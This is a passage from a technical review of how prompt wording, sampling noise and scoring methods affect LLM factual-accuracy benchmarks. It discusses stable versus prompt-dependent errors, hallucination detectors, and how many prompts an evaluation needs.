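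On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate at four of the six model sizes. Qwen-3 8B's rate, for example, rose from 16.3% to 20.2%. None of the six models answered more than 5% of these questions correctly, so almost all their mismatches were between wrong answers and refusals. Reasoning can change the balance between the two without adding much knowledge. With reasoning, Qwen-3 8B's wrong answers to the original questions fell from 48.0% to 39.9%, while its refusals rose from 49.0% to 57.8%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) also found that reasoning reduced this model's wrong answers on SimpleQA, by 47.1%.

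Unequal question counts also weaken the comparison between the two modes. Faghih and colleagues accepted a grade only if at least three of four LLM judges agreed, including both GPT judges. On TruthfulQA, this left 343 to 388 of the 511 questions for the Qwen-3 models without reasoning, but only 226 to 293 with it. The missing questions probably include many with unclear answers, and these may also be the ones whose grades change most easily. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning could come from leaving them out.

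Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found no reliable effect of model size on sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on classification and reasoning tasks, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across four versions of the prompt. The correlation between size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was 8 points for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and 50 points for the larger Mistral-7B.

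These results do not contradict the Qwen-3 results. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared models from different developers, so differences in training could outweigh differences in size, while the six Qwen-3 models have much more in common. Karmakar and Chatterjee also changed prompts in ways that went beyond paraphrase, such as adding worked examples or moving the instruction. A larger model is probably steadier than a smaller one from the same family, but size is a poor guide to steadiness across families.

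### Newer models

In more recent models, gains on some questions also partly cancel losses on others, though the best evidence comes from adding irrelevant text rather than rewording questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from SimpleQA Verified. They sampled 20 answers to each question with this text and 20 without, then estimated how much the text changed the chance of a correct answer.

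GPT-5.5's overall accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, from 50.0%. The average change per question, ignoring direction, was 2.4 points after correcting for random variation between samples. Accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 11.0 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell by 5.9 points and its average change was 6.9 points, so most of its changes went in the same direction. The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero, so a list of questions that are unstable for one model would be little help in predicting another model's failures.

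Some of the strongest models of late 2026 also still show a large gap between usually succeeding and always succeeding. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave models 136 groups of four closely related elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a group's four tasks four times.

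| Model | Accuracy on a single try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are 4.4 points apart on a single try but almost 19 points apart when every answer must be correct. These figures do not estimate strict accuracy on facts, because the tasks in a group can have different answers and about three-quarters of the wrong answers across the 18 models tested came from misreading images. Kelly and colleagues also selected tasks that earlier models had failed at least once.

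### Does it help if the model paraphrases the question itself?

Models often answer a question correctly when it is worded differently, so Faghih and colleagues prompted models to write several paraphrases of each question, use them to understand it better, and then give a single answer. They tested this on part of SimpleQA with seven models. The last column below, calculated from their results, gives the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

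| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
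| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

Self-paraphrasing raised the share of correct answers for six of the seven models, which Faghih and colleagues interpret as improved performance. But for five of the six, wrong answers rose much more than correct ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its wrong answers by 28.7, or about nine additional errors for each additional correct answer. The simplest explanation is that the prompt made these models guess more often.

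*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) criticises this kind of scoring because it rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, which never earns a point. Wei and colleagues suggest instead giving one point for a correct answer, zero for a question not attempted, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, self-paraphrasing raises the scores of only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o is the only model whose correct answers fell, but its wrong answers fell by more. Self-paraphrasing would raise GPT-3.5-Turbo's score only if the penalty were less than about a ninth of a point.

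It is also unclear whether the paraphrases caused the changes. Asking for a single final answer may itself discourage a model from declining, even though the prompt also tells it to say when it doesn't know. A control prompt that asked for a final answer without any paraphrases would help separate the two effects.

The best evidence for the method comes from GPT-4.1, whose correct answers rose by 2.4 points and wrong answers by only 0.2. Even this gain is less than a quarter of the 11-point gap between its original and best-case accuracy in the main experiment.

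## Stable errors and unstable errors

A model that is wrong about where Anne Redpath died might answer London to one wording of the question and Southampton to another, or it might answer London every time.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) show the difference with a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Two versions of Llama 3 8B made the same mistake. When the team shuffled the answer options, the base model switched between drugs. The Instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions, kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

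### Causes, harms and remedies

An unstable error suggests that the model does not strongly favour any one answer, so an irrelevant detail can change the answer it gives. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such errors confabulations. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib with the same prompt each time, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. A stable error is more likely to come from the training text, for example from a common misconception or outdated information.

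Stable and unstable errors also cause different harms. Unstable answers confuse users, erode their trust, and let people with an agenda keep asking until they get the answer they want. Stable errors spread misinformation and are harder for users to notice, since someone who rephrases the question gets the same false answer and may take it as confirmation.

A remedy for one kind of error may not work on the other. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy method samples ten answers to a question, groups those that entail each other, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. When the spread is wide, a system can decline to answer or search for the answer. But if a model always wrongly answers London, all ten answers fall into one group and the method detects no error. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such systematic errors. Correcting them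 requires an outside source or better training data.

### Prompt multiplicity

In February 2026, Ganesh and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of a benchmark score rests on each kind of answer. They use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where different prompts produce different answers to individual questions, and they are mainly interested in prompts with similar overall accuracy. They define two quantities:

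- The ambiguity of a benchmark is the share of its questions for which at least two prompts produce different answers.
- The self-consistency of a question is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer.

Both compare the answers themselves rather than their grades, so a change from London to Southampton counts.

Suppose a model answers four multiple-choice questions, each under ten different prompts. For each question, the ten prompts form 45 pairs, and self-consistency is the share of those pairs with matching answers.

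| Question | Answers under ten prompts | Matching pairs | Self-consistency | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 correct | 45 | 1.00 | stable correct answer |
| 2 | 9 correct, 1 wrong | 36 | 0.80 | stable correct answer |
| 3 | the same wrong option 10 times | 45 | 1.00 | stable error |
| 4 | 5 correct, 3 for one wrong option, 2 for another | 14 | 0.31 | prompt-dependent answer |

Ambiguity is 50%, because the answers to questions 2 and 4 change at least once. The last column uses a threshold of 0.8. An answer is stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, which in practice means that about nine prompts in ten must produce the same option. Anything lower is prompt-dependent, whether or not the benchmark's own prompt happens to produce the correct option. (Ganesh and colleagues' own names for the three classes are prompt-agnostic factuality, prompt-agnostic errors and randomness.)

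If the model answers question 4 correctly with the benchmark's own prompt, its ordinary accuracy is 75%, but only 50% of its answers are both stable and correct. Researchers choose the threshold. Ganesh and colleagues repeated the analysis at 0.7 and 0.9, which moved questions between classes but did not change their main conclusions.

A weakness of this scheme is that the prompt-dependent class is very broad. A question that a model answers correctly under eight out of ten prompts falls below the threshold, as does one on which it is purely guessing. Ganesh and colleagues accept this because they want to measure harm, and they argue that an unreliable answer does similar harm whether the model is guessing or has trouble producing information it has stored. That is reasonable for an audit, but someone trying to repair the model would need to know which of the two was the cause.

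### Same accuracy, different errors

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks. The models had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and the newest were the Llama 3 models of 2024. For each question, a program calculated the perplexity of every option, which measures how improbable a text is according to the model, adjusted for length. The option with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's answer, though the answer might have been different if the model had written one.

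The changes to the prompt differed by benchmark. For TruthfulQA, the team put six example questions and answers before each question and shuffled them into 50 orders. For Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, it shuffled the answer options 20 times. Wiki-FACTOR, in which the model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, was the only benchmark that involved rewording. The team used ten automatic paraphrases, and nobody checked that they kept the same meaning.

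The table gives results for five of the models. Accuracy is the average over all prompts.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ambiguity | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 22.9% | 13.8% | 29.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.8% | 17.3% | 37.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.9% | 18.5% | 40.1% | 48.3% |
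| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

On Med-HALT, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across the 20 orderings, but its answer changed on 58% of the questions. Ten of the 16 models changed their answers on more than half of the questions, and four of these, including Llama 2 13B, had a standard deviation below 0.5 points. Llama 2 13B Chat changed its answer on about twice as many questions as Llama 3 8B Instruct, although their accuracy was almost the same.

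TruthfulQA errors were mostly stable. GPT-J gave the same answer under all 50 orders to 86.2% of the questions. Its average accuracy was 22.9%, so it can have answered at most 22.9% of the questions correctly every time. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer every time to at least 63.3% of the questions, which is at least 82% of its errors. By the same calculation, at least two-thirds of the errors were stable for each of the 16 models.

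Ganesh and colleagues attribute this contrast to the questions, since TruthfulQA's questions invite common falsehoods, while on Med-HALT the models may mostly be guessing. Many of the unstable Med-HALT answers were numbers. For example, when asked for the minimum number of lobes needed to form a permanent tooth, Llama 3 8B Instruct chose one, two, three and four at different times.

The different prompt changes could also explain part of the contrast. Shuffling options can change the answer of a model that favours a particular position, such as the first. This could not happen on TruthfulQA, where the prompt did not include the options. The TruthfulQA questions also kept their original wording, so the result does not show that the errors would persist if the questions were paraphrased. On Wiki-FACTOR, where the wording changed, ambiguity was between 37% and 48%.

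Some of the other benchmarks gave extreme results. On FEVER, where models judge whether claims are true, Bloom 7.1B had an ambiguity of 0.6% and an accuracy of 50.0%. Its answers were almost perfectly stable but no more accurate than chance, as would happen if it gave the same verdict on nearly every claim.

### Why error detectors miss stable errors

Many tools for detecting false answers measure how uncertain the model is. Ganesh and colleagues tested four such measures: the perplexity of the chosen option, the spread of probability across all the options, the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer, and the probability that the model says "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct. For each of the 16 models, they compared each detector's average score on correct and incorrect answers, and then on stable and prompt-dependent answers.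 They used a statistical test across the models to check whether each difference was larger than chance would explain.

Across four detectors and three benchmarks, detector scores differed significantly (*p* < 0.05) between stable and prompt-dependent answers in 11 of 12 tests, and between correct and incorrect answers in six of 12. On TruthfulQA, where stable errors are most common, no detector's scores differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers.

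The detectors follow consistency more closely than correctness. But Ganesh and colleagues' conclusion that they detect consistency rather than correctness is too strong, because six of the 12 results were significant. The tests also compare averages, so they provide little evidence of how well a detector would sort individual answers.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, used resampling to separate stable errors from unstable ones. They asked four models questions from TriviaQA (general trivia) and SciQ (science). For each question a model got wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The prompt stayed the same, so these errors are stable under resampling but not necessarily under rewording.

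Tan and colleagues scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow almost by definition, because they selected these errors for having no variation in meaning.

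Their results are more informative for probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored 0.86–0.96 on unstable errors and 0.75–0.86 on stable ones. Stable errors are therefore also harder to detect from internal activity, but can still be partly detected.

Stable errors may also make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that varying errors became much less frequent as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

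### Retrieval can make a stable answer unstable

Looking up the answer may correct a stable error, but the search results can depend on the prompt's wording. Ganesh and colleagues added retrieval from Wikipedia to their models and tested them on paraphrases of Wiki-FACTOR and FEVER. Their search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the prompt, so a paraphrase can easily bring up a different passage.

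Retrieval increased the number of stable correct answers. It also turned many stable errors into prompt-dependent answers, and a smaller number of prompt-dependent answers into stable errors. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct without retrieval mostly answered that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. With retrieval, some paraphrases brought up a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model gave that year instead. For the other paraphrases, it kept its original answer. Self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45, but this was an improvement because the model was now right some of the time. Retrieval did harm in another case, where a passage about a boxing trainer contained little useful information for the search, and unrelated documents sometimes led the model away from an answer it had mostly got right.

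Ganesh and colleagues tested whether the search caused the instability by counting how often different paraphrases retrieved different documents. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on Wiki-FACTOR, this happened for 73% of the questions with prompt-dependent answers, but only 27% of those with stable correct answers. On FEVER, the figures were 93% and 88%, and for two of the other models the figure was higher for questions with stable correct answers. The evidence that retrieval causes the instability is therefore much stronger for Wiki-FACTOR.

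Retrieval can also make answers steadier overall. Hagström and colleagues found that Atlas gave matching answers to paraphrases more often with retrieval than without it.

### Raising the temperature

Researchers have also tried to measure how firmly a model holds an answer without changing the question. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, do it by changing the temperature. Their Factual Robustness Score combines two quantities:

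- *H*, the initial entropy, measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the ten most likely tokens at each step of its original answer. It runs from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (evenly spread).
- *t*, the breaking temperature, is the lowest temperature at which fewer than half of ten sampled answers are correct. The team raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 in steps of 0.2.

In the simplest version of the score, these give

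*f* = (1 − *H*)(*t* + 1) − *H*/(*t* + 1),

and the score is (*f* + 1)/(*f* + 2). An answer with an entropy of 0.1 that breaks at temperature 1 has *f* = 1.75 and a score of 0.73. A stricter version raises (1 − *H*) to a higher power, which penalises initial uncertainty more heavily.

An answer that never breaks scores 1, and one that breaks scores at most 0.8, so a model's average depends heavily on how many of its answers never break. Averages over three question sets ranged from 0.76 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.94 for Qwen 2.5 14B, with GPT-4o-mini at 0.92. Qwen's average means that at least two-thirds of its answers never broke.

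Initial entropy predicted the breaking temperature only loosely, with an average correlation of −0.48. Numerical answers were the most robust and people's names the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest that names may be less robust because they are longer. Each extra token is another chance for an error, so the score partly reflects answer length.

Fastowski and colleagues calculated the Factual Robustness Score only for questions that the model had first answered correctly. Because this excludes the model's initial errors, however stable, the score cannot show whether stable answers tend to be true.

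### Adding a neutral sentence

In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (August 2026), Wu, Jiang and Aragam add a sentence on the same topic before a question, leaving the question itself unchanged. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measure how far the distribution of answers shifts. They call this measure cross-contextual consistency, or C3.

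For short answers, if *pₐ* is the share of samples giving answer *a* without the added sentences and *qₐ* is the share with them, C3 is approximately

1 − ½ Σ(*pₐ* − *qₐ*)².

If a model answers Edinburgh 80% of the time without the added sentences and 40% with them, and London otherwise, its C3 is 0.84. But a model that gives each city half the time in both conditions gets a perfect 1, even though it is only guessing, because C3 measures whether the context shifts the overall mix of answers, not whether individual answers agree. Wu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that compares individual answers across the two conditions. It would give the guessing model 0.5, and it predicted correctness almost as well as C3.

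Unlike Fastowski and colleagues, they included questions that models got wrong. The table shows the average AUROC over 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on three benchmarks of factual or everyday knowledge. Here it is the chance that a measure ranks a question the model usually gets right above one it usually gets wrong. (For FActScore, models write short biographies and a program checks each claim.)

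| Measure | SimpleQA Verified | FActScore | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.823 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| Agreement when the same prompt is repeated | 0.792 | 0.858 | 0.643 |
| Agreement across paraphrases | 0.773 | 0.828 | 0.634 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.496 | 0.542 |

C3 and repeating the same question both predicted correctness fairly well. On SimpleQA Verified, repeating the question did better than C3 for five of the 16 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agreement across paraphrases did slightly worse than both on average. Wu and colleagues suspect that some of their paraphrases changed the question's meaning.

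### From stable to true

An answer can stay the same however one asks and still be false, as can happen with a widely repeated misconception. One TruthfulQA question asks who was the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her seat on a bus to a white passenger. The popular answer is Rosa Parks, but Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose Parks and kept to that answer when Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the examples. A user who took this stability as evidence of truth would become more confident in a false answer.

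Llama 3 8B Instruct never changed its answer on 82.9% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its average accuracy was 39.3%, so at most 47% of those unchanging answers were correct. For GPT-J, at most 27% of the unchanging answers were correct, barely above its overall accuracy of 23%. None of the 16 models was right on more than half of the questions where its answer never changed.

TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test of the inference from stability to truth, because so many of its questions have a popular false answer. SimpleQA Verified mostly asks about obscure details, which rarely have a popular false answer for a model to learn, so a model that doesn't know the answer is more likely to vary. Stability is therefore better evidence of truth in some subjects than in others, and it is weakest where a falsehood is common in the training text.

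Misconceptions also occur on subjects where they can do harm. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and language models on 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong on 44.8% and the people on 36.2%. GPT-4, the most accurate model, was wrong on 41.6%. The models did better on myths widely debunked in the scientific literature, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, and worse on myths about autistic people's social and emotional capacities, such as the claim that they have no empathy. These error rates do not show whether a model would repeat the same myth however the statement was worded.

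Asking a second model may catch more stable errors than rewording the question. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. This small overlap suggests that many stable errors are specific to one model rather than misconceptions learned from text that both models saw. Adding a probe that read another model's internal activity also improved their detection of self-consistent errors, from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. But Tan and colleagues used ordinary trivia and science questions. On a question like the one about Rosa Parks, two models that learned from similar text could easily give the same false answer.

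## How much instability the test itself produces

A model's grade can change between two wordings of a prompt for reasons unrelated to the wording. The scoring program may miss a correct answer because of its format, random sampling may produce a different answer, or the LLM judge may grade the same answer differently. Researchers have to separate these effects from the model's sensitivity to wording.

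### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma-2 9B, on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates vary the text around a question, such as the instruction and the labels on the answer options.

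They compared an LLM judge with two older scoring methods. Log-likelihood scoring, used for multiple-choice questions, picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability and ignores what the model would write. If a template requires a reply beginning "I have chosen option", the probability of the bare letter "A" may be a poor indicator of the model's choice. Answer matching compares the written answer with the reference word by word, so "Fifty years" gets only half credit when the reference is "50 years".

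The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, which is chance level, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With an LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but across 12 templates that would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The range was probably 1.7.)

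Rankings of the models also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under both templates and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The last column comes from a separate check in which people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, older scoring | Rank correlation, LLM judge | Questions whose correctness changed between templates |
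|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 48% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 34% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 32% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 12% |

On MATH, the older scoring program simplified expressions and recognised equivalent ones, and its rankings were as steady as the judge's, so the problem is rigid scoring rather than the use of a program. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14.1 to 1.8 points, so newer models do not explain the improvement.

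Karmakar and Chatterjee had the same problem. They excluded a fifth prompt version, which changed the format, from their sensitivity measure because its results on ARC-Challenge reflected the scoring program rather than ordinary robustness.

### Steady scores and changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. Their evidence is good for overall scores, but across the six benchmarks, 27% of individual questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Rigid scoring cannot explain the changes in the last column of the table, because people graded those answers. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed between templates, yet the correctness of its answers changed on 7 of the 50 questions checked.

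This fits the results of Faghih and colleagues, who found that many grades on free-form answers changed while accuracy stayed similar, and of Ganesh and colleagues, who found the same with multiple-choice questions. Hua and colleagues seem to disagree with Faghih and colleagues because they varied the templates and mainly compared overall scores, in which gains and losses cancel, whereas Faghih and colleagues varied the questions and compared the grade on each one.

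Hua and colleagues added a sentence before each of 50 SimpleQA questions, such as one telling the model to let its knowledge shine, and left the questions unchanged. The correctness of GPT-4.1-mini's answers changed on 12% of the questions. In Faghih and colleagues' July study, 18% of SimpleQA questions received more than one grade from the same model when paraphrased. The two results are compatible, because with only 50 questions the 12% could easily have been anything from 6% to 24%. Faghih and colleagues also counted changes between wrong answers and refusals, which would raise their figure.

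### Paraphrased questions and model rankings

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) kept the template fixed and paraphrased the questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and 34 models answered them.

Most models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement between rankings, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. On average, models changed their answers to 15–30% of the questions across the six wordings.

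Bad paraphrases may account for some of the lower scores. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which could change the question in HellaSwag, where the task is to choose how an unfinished passage continues. Lunardi and colleagues defend the paraphrases by showing that models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew. But the number of distinct answers can never fall as wordings are added, and paraphrases that changed the meaning would also raise it.

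Models may have memorised the original wording, which could also explain part of the drop. Older benchmarks tended to have more models that scored lower on paraphrases, but the correlation was weak and, with only six benchmarks, not statistically significant.

Scoring can also produce false stability. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones gave more consistent answers, which Lunardi and colleagues could not fully explain. On each of the six benchmarks, the six weakest models had almost the same accuracy (for example, about 22% on ARC-Challenge, 25% on HellaSwag and 23% on MMLU). This would happen if each model nearly always chose the same option number, which would also make its answers almost perfectly consistent.

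### Chance and greedy decoding

Sampling produces mixed results even when wording has no effect. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, whatever the wording, and a researcher samples one answer for each of five wordings. All five are correct with probability 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. The other 83% of the time, the results are mixed.

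| Chance of a correct answer under every wording | All five correct | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 94% |
| 70% | 17% | 83% |
| 90% | 59% | 41% |
| 99% | 95% | 5% |

If a model had a 70% chance of answering each question on a benchmark correctly, regardless of wording, its strict accuracy over five wordings (correct on all five) would be 17% and its best-case accuracy (correct on at least one) nearly 100%. Its overall accuracy would stay steady, with a standard deviation between wordings of only about 1.4 points on 1,000 questions.

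The variance of a single graded answer is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that it is correct. As *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) points out, this is largest when *p* is one half, so a single sample is least informative about the questions where the model is most uncertain.

Greedy decoding removes the sampling, but it can turn a tiny difference in probability into a different answer. Suppose the model assigns 50.1% to Edinburgh and 49.9% to London under one wording, and a paraphrase reverses the two. Greedy decoding then gives the correct answer to one wording and a wrong answer to the other, although the probability of each city changed by only 0.2 points. Greedy decoding can also hide a large effect. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of Edinburgh from 90% to 55%, the answer stays the same.

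Greedy decoding is also not perfectly repeatable in practice. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so small differences in how a server runs the calculation can change which token has the highest probability. Faghih and colleagues (October 2026) reran four models on GSM8K with identical settings, and between 1.2% and 2.3% of the individual grades changed. Because each question had about seven wordings, the share of wordings answered correctly changed for 5.5–11.6% of questions. Measures that combine several wordings of a question are therefore more affected by this noise than accuracy is.

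### Repeating the same prompt

The simplest way to measure this noise is to give the model the same prompt several times. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions meant to measure the same thing. Only instability beyond what appears between repeated runs can be attributed to the changed prompt.

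A small experiment from July 2026 compared how much models' scores changed when a prompt was varied with how much they changed when the same prompt was repeated. The design is a useful example, although the experiment tested honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rather than factuality. It used seven basic prompts and 14 models, and ran each original prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations four times. On sycophancy, almost every model's score changed more when the prompt was varied. The other two tests gave less clear results, and seven prompts are too few to support general conclusions.

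A fair comparison needs the same number of answers on both sides. If the chance of a correct answer is 70%, an average over four answers has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, compared with 10 for an average over 20. Comparing averages over different numbers of answers could make the prompt seem to matter when it does not.

### Crossing wordings with repeats

A fuller design tests every wording of a question several times, not just the original. Faghih and colleagues did this in October with four models and 402 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and they sampled five answers to each wording at temperature 0.7.

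Let *pᵢ* be the chance of a correct answer under wording *i*. Two samples from that wording differ in correctness with probability 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). One sample from wording *i* and one from wording *j* differ with probability

*pᵢ*(1 − *pⱼ*) + *pⱼ*(1 − *pᵢ*).

The disagreement between the two wordings, minus the average disagreement within them, equals (*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*)². This is zero if the wording makes no difference, however noisy the answers are.

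Two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The 10.6-point difference, about 60% of the disagreement between wordings, is due to wording. The rest would have appeared even if the question had been repeated in the same words.

Answers disagreed more across different wordings of a question than across repeats of the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where only about 1% of answers were correct, leaving little room for variation. In the same 11 combinations, making one attempt at each of five wordings gave significantly higher best-case accuracy and lower strict accuracy than making five attempts at one wording. Across all 12, the differences were 1.1–9.7 points for best-case accuracy and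 0.5–11.3 points for strict accuracy. Sampling noise therefore accounts for a substantial part of the instability, but not all of it.

Without repeated runs, researchers cannot separate the effect of the prompt from run-to-run noise. *Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in scores into differences between questions, between prompts and between runs, but it has only one run per prompt. Run-to-run noise is therefore counted as variation between prompts, and the paper treats that figure as an upper bound. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly separates variation due to the choice of questions from variation due to sampling the answers.

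### How many prompts are enough?

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a procedure for deciding how many prompts a test needs:

1. Choose an acceptable error and level of confidence. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define the changes that preserve the meaning, such as rewording the instruction or reordering the answer options.
3. Run one reference model on many random combinations of these changes. They use 100 and treat the average over all 100 as the true value. Then find the smallest number of combinations whose average is almost always within the acceptable error. The variance must also be close enough.
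4. Test every model on that number of combinations, and report the spread of scores as well as the average.

The reference model can be a cheap one. Llama-3.1-8B needed more prompts than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so it gave a safe estimate for it.

If accuracy has a standard deviation of *σ* across prompts, estimating average accuracy with an acceptable error of *ε* takes roughly (1.645*σ*/*ε*)² prompts. For an error of one point, that is about 11 prompts if the standard deviation is 2 points and about 68 if it is 5 points. Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge would need one prompt with an LLM judge, but about 2,100 with log-likelihood scoring.

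Even 2,100 prompts would not correct errors caused by the scoring method. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink with averaging, such as those from the choice of questions, prompts and runs, from the effects of fixed choices such as the scoring method. If the scoring program rejects correct answers, adding prompts makes the score more precise but leaves it too low.

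Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that their ranges of scores often overlapped, so a researcher could pick a prompt that favoured a particular model. Their SimpleQA results do not isolate the effect of the prompt, because each run also used different worked examples and a different random selection of 1,000 questions. For a model with 40% accuracy, the choice of questions alone would give a standard deviation of about 1.4 points in its score. GPT-4o also ran at temperature 1, which added sampling noise.

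A test can use more than one wording without needing more prompts than an ordinary run. Faghih and colleagues found in October that asking half the questions in two wordings each usually gave average accuracy within 5 points of the full result. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this also worked for strict and best-case accuracy over two wordings. It was much less reliable on the smaller TruthfulQA and MATH-500 sets.

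### Judges that depend on their own prompts

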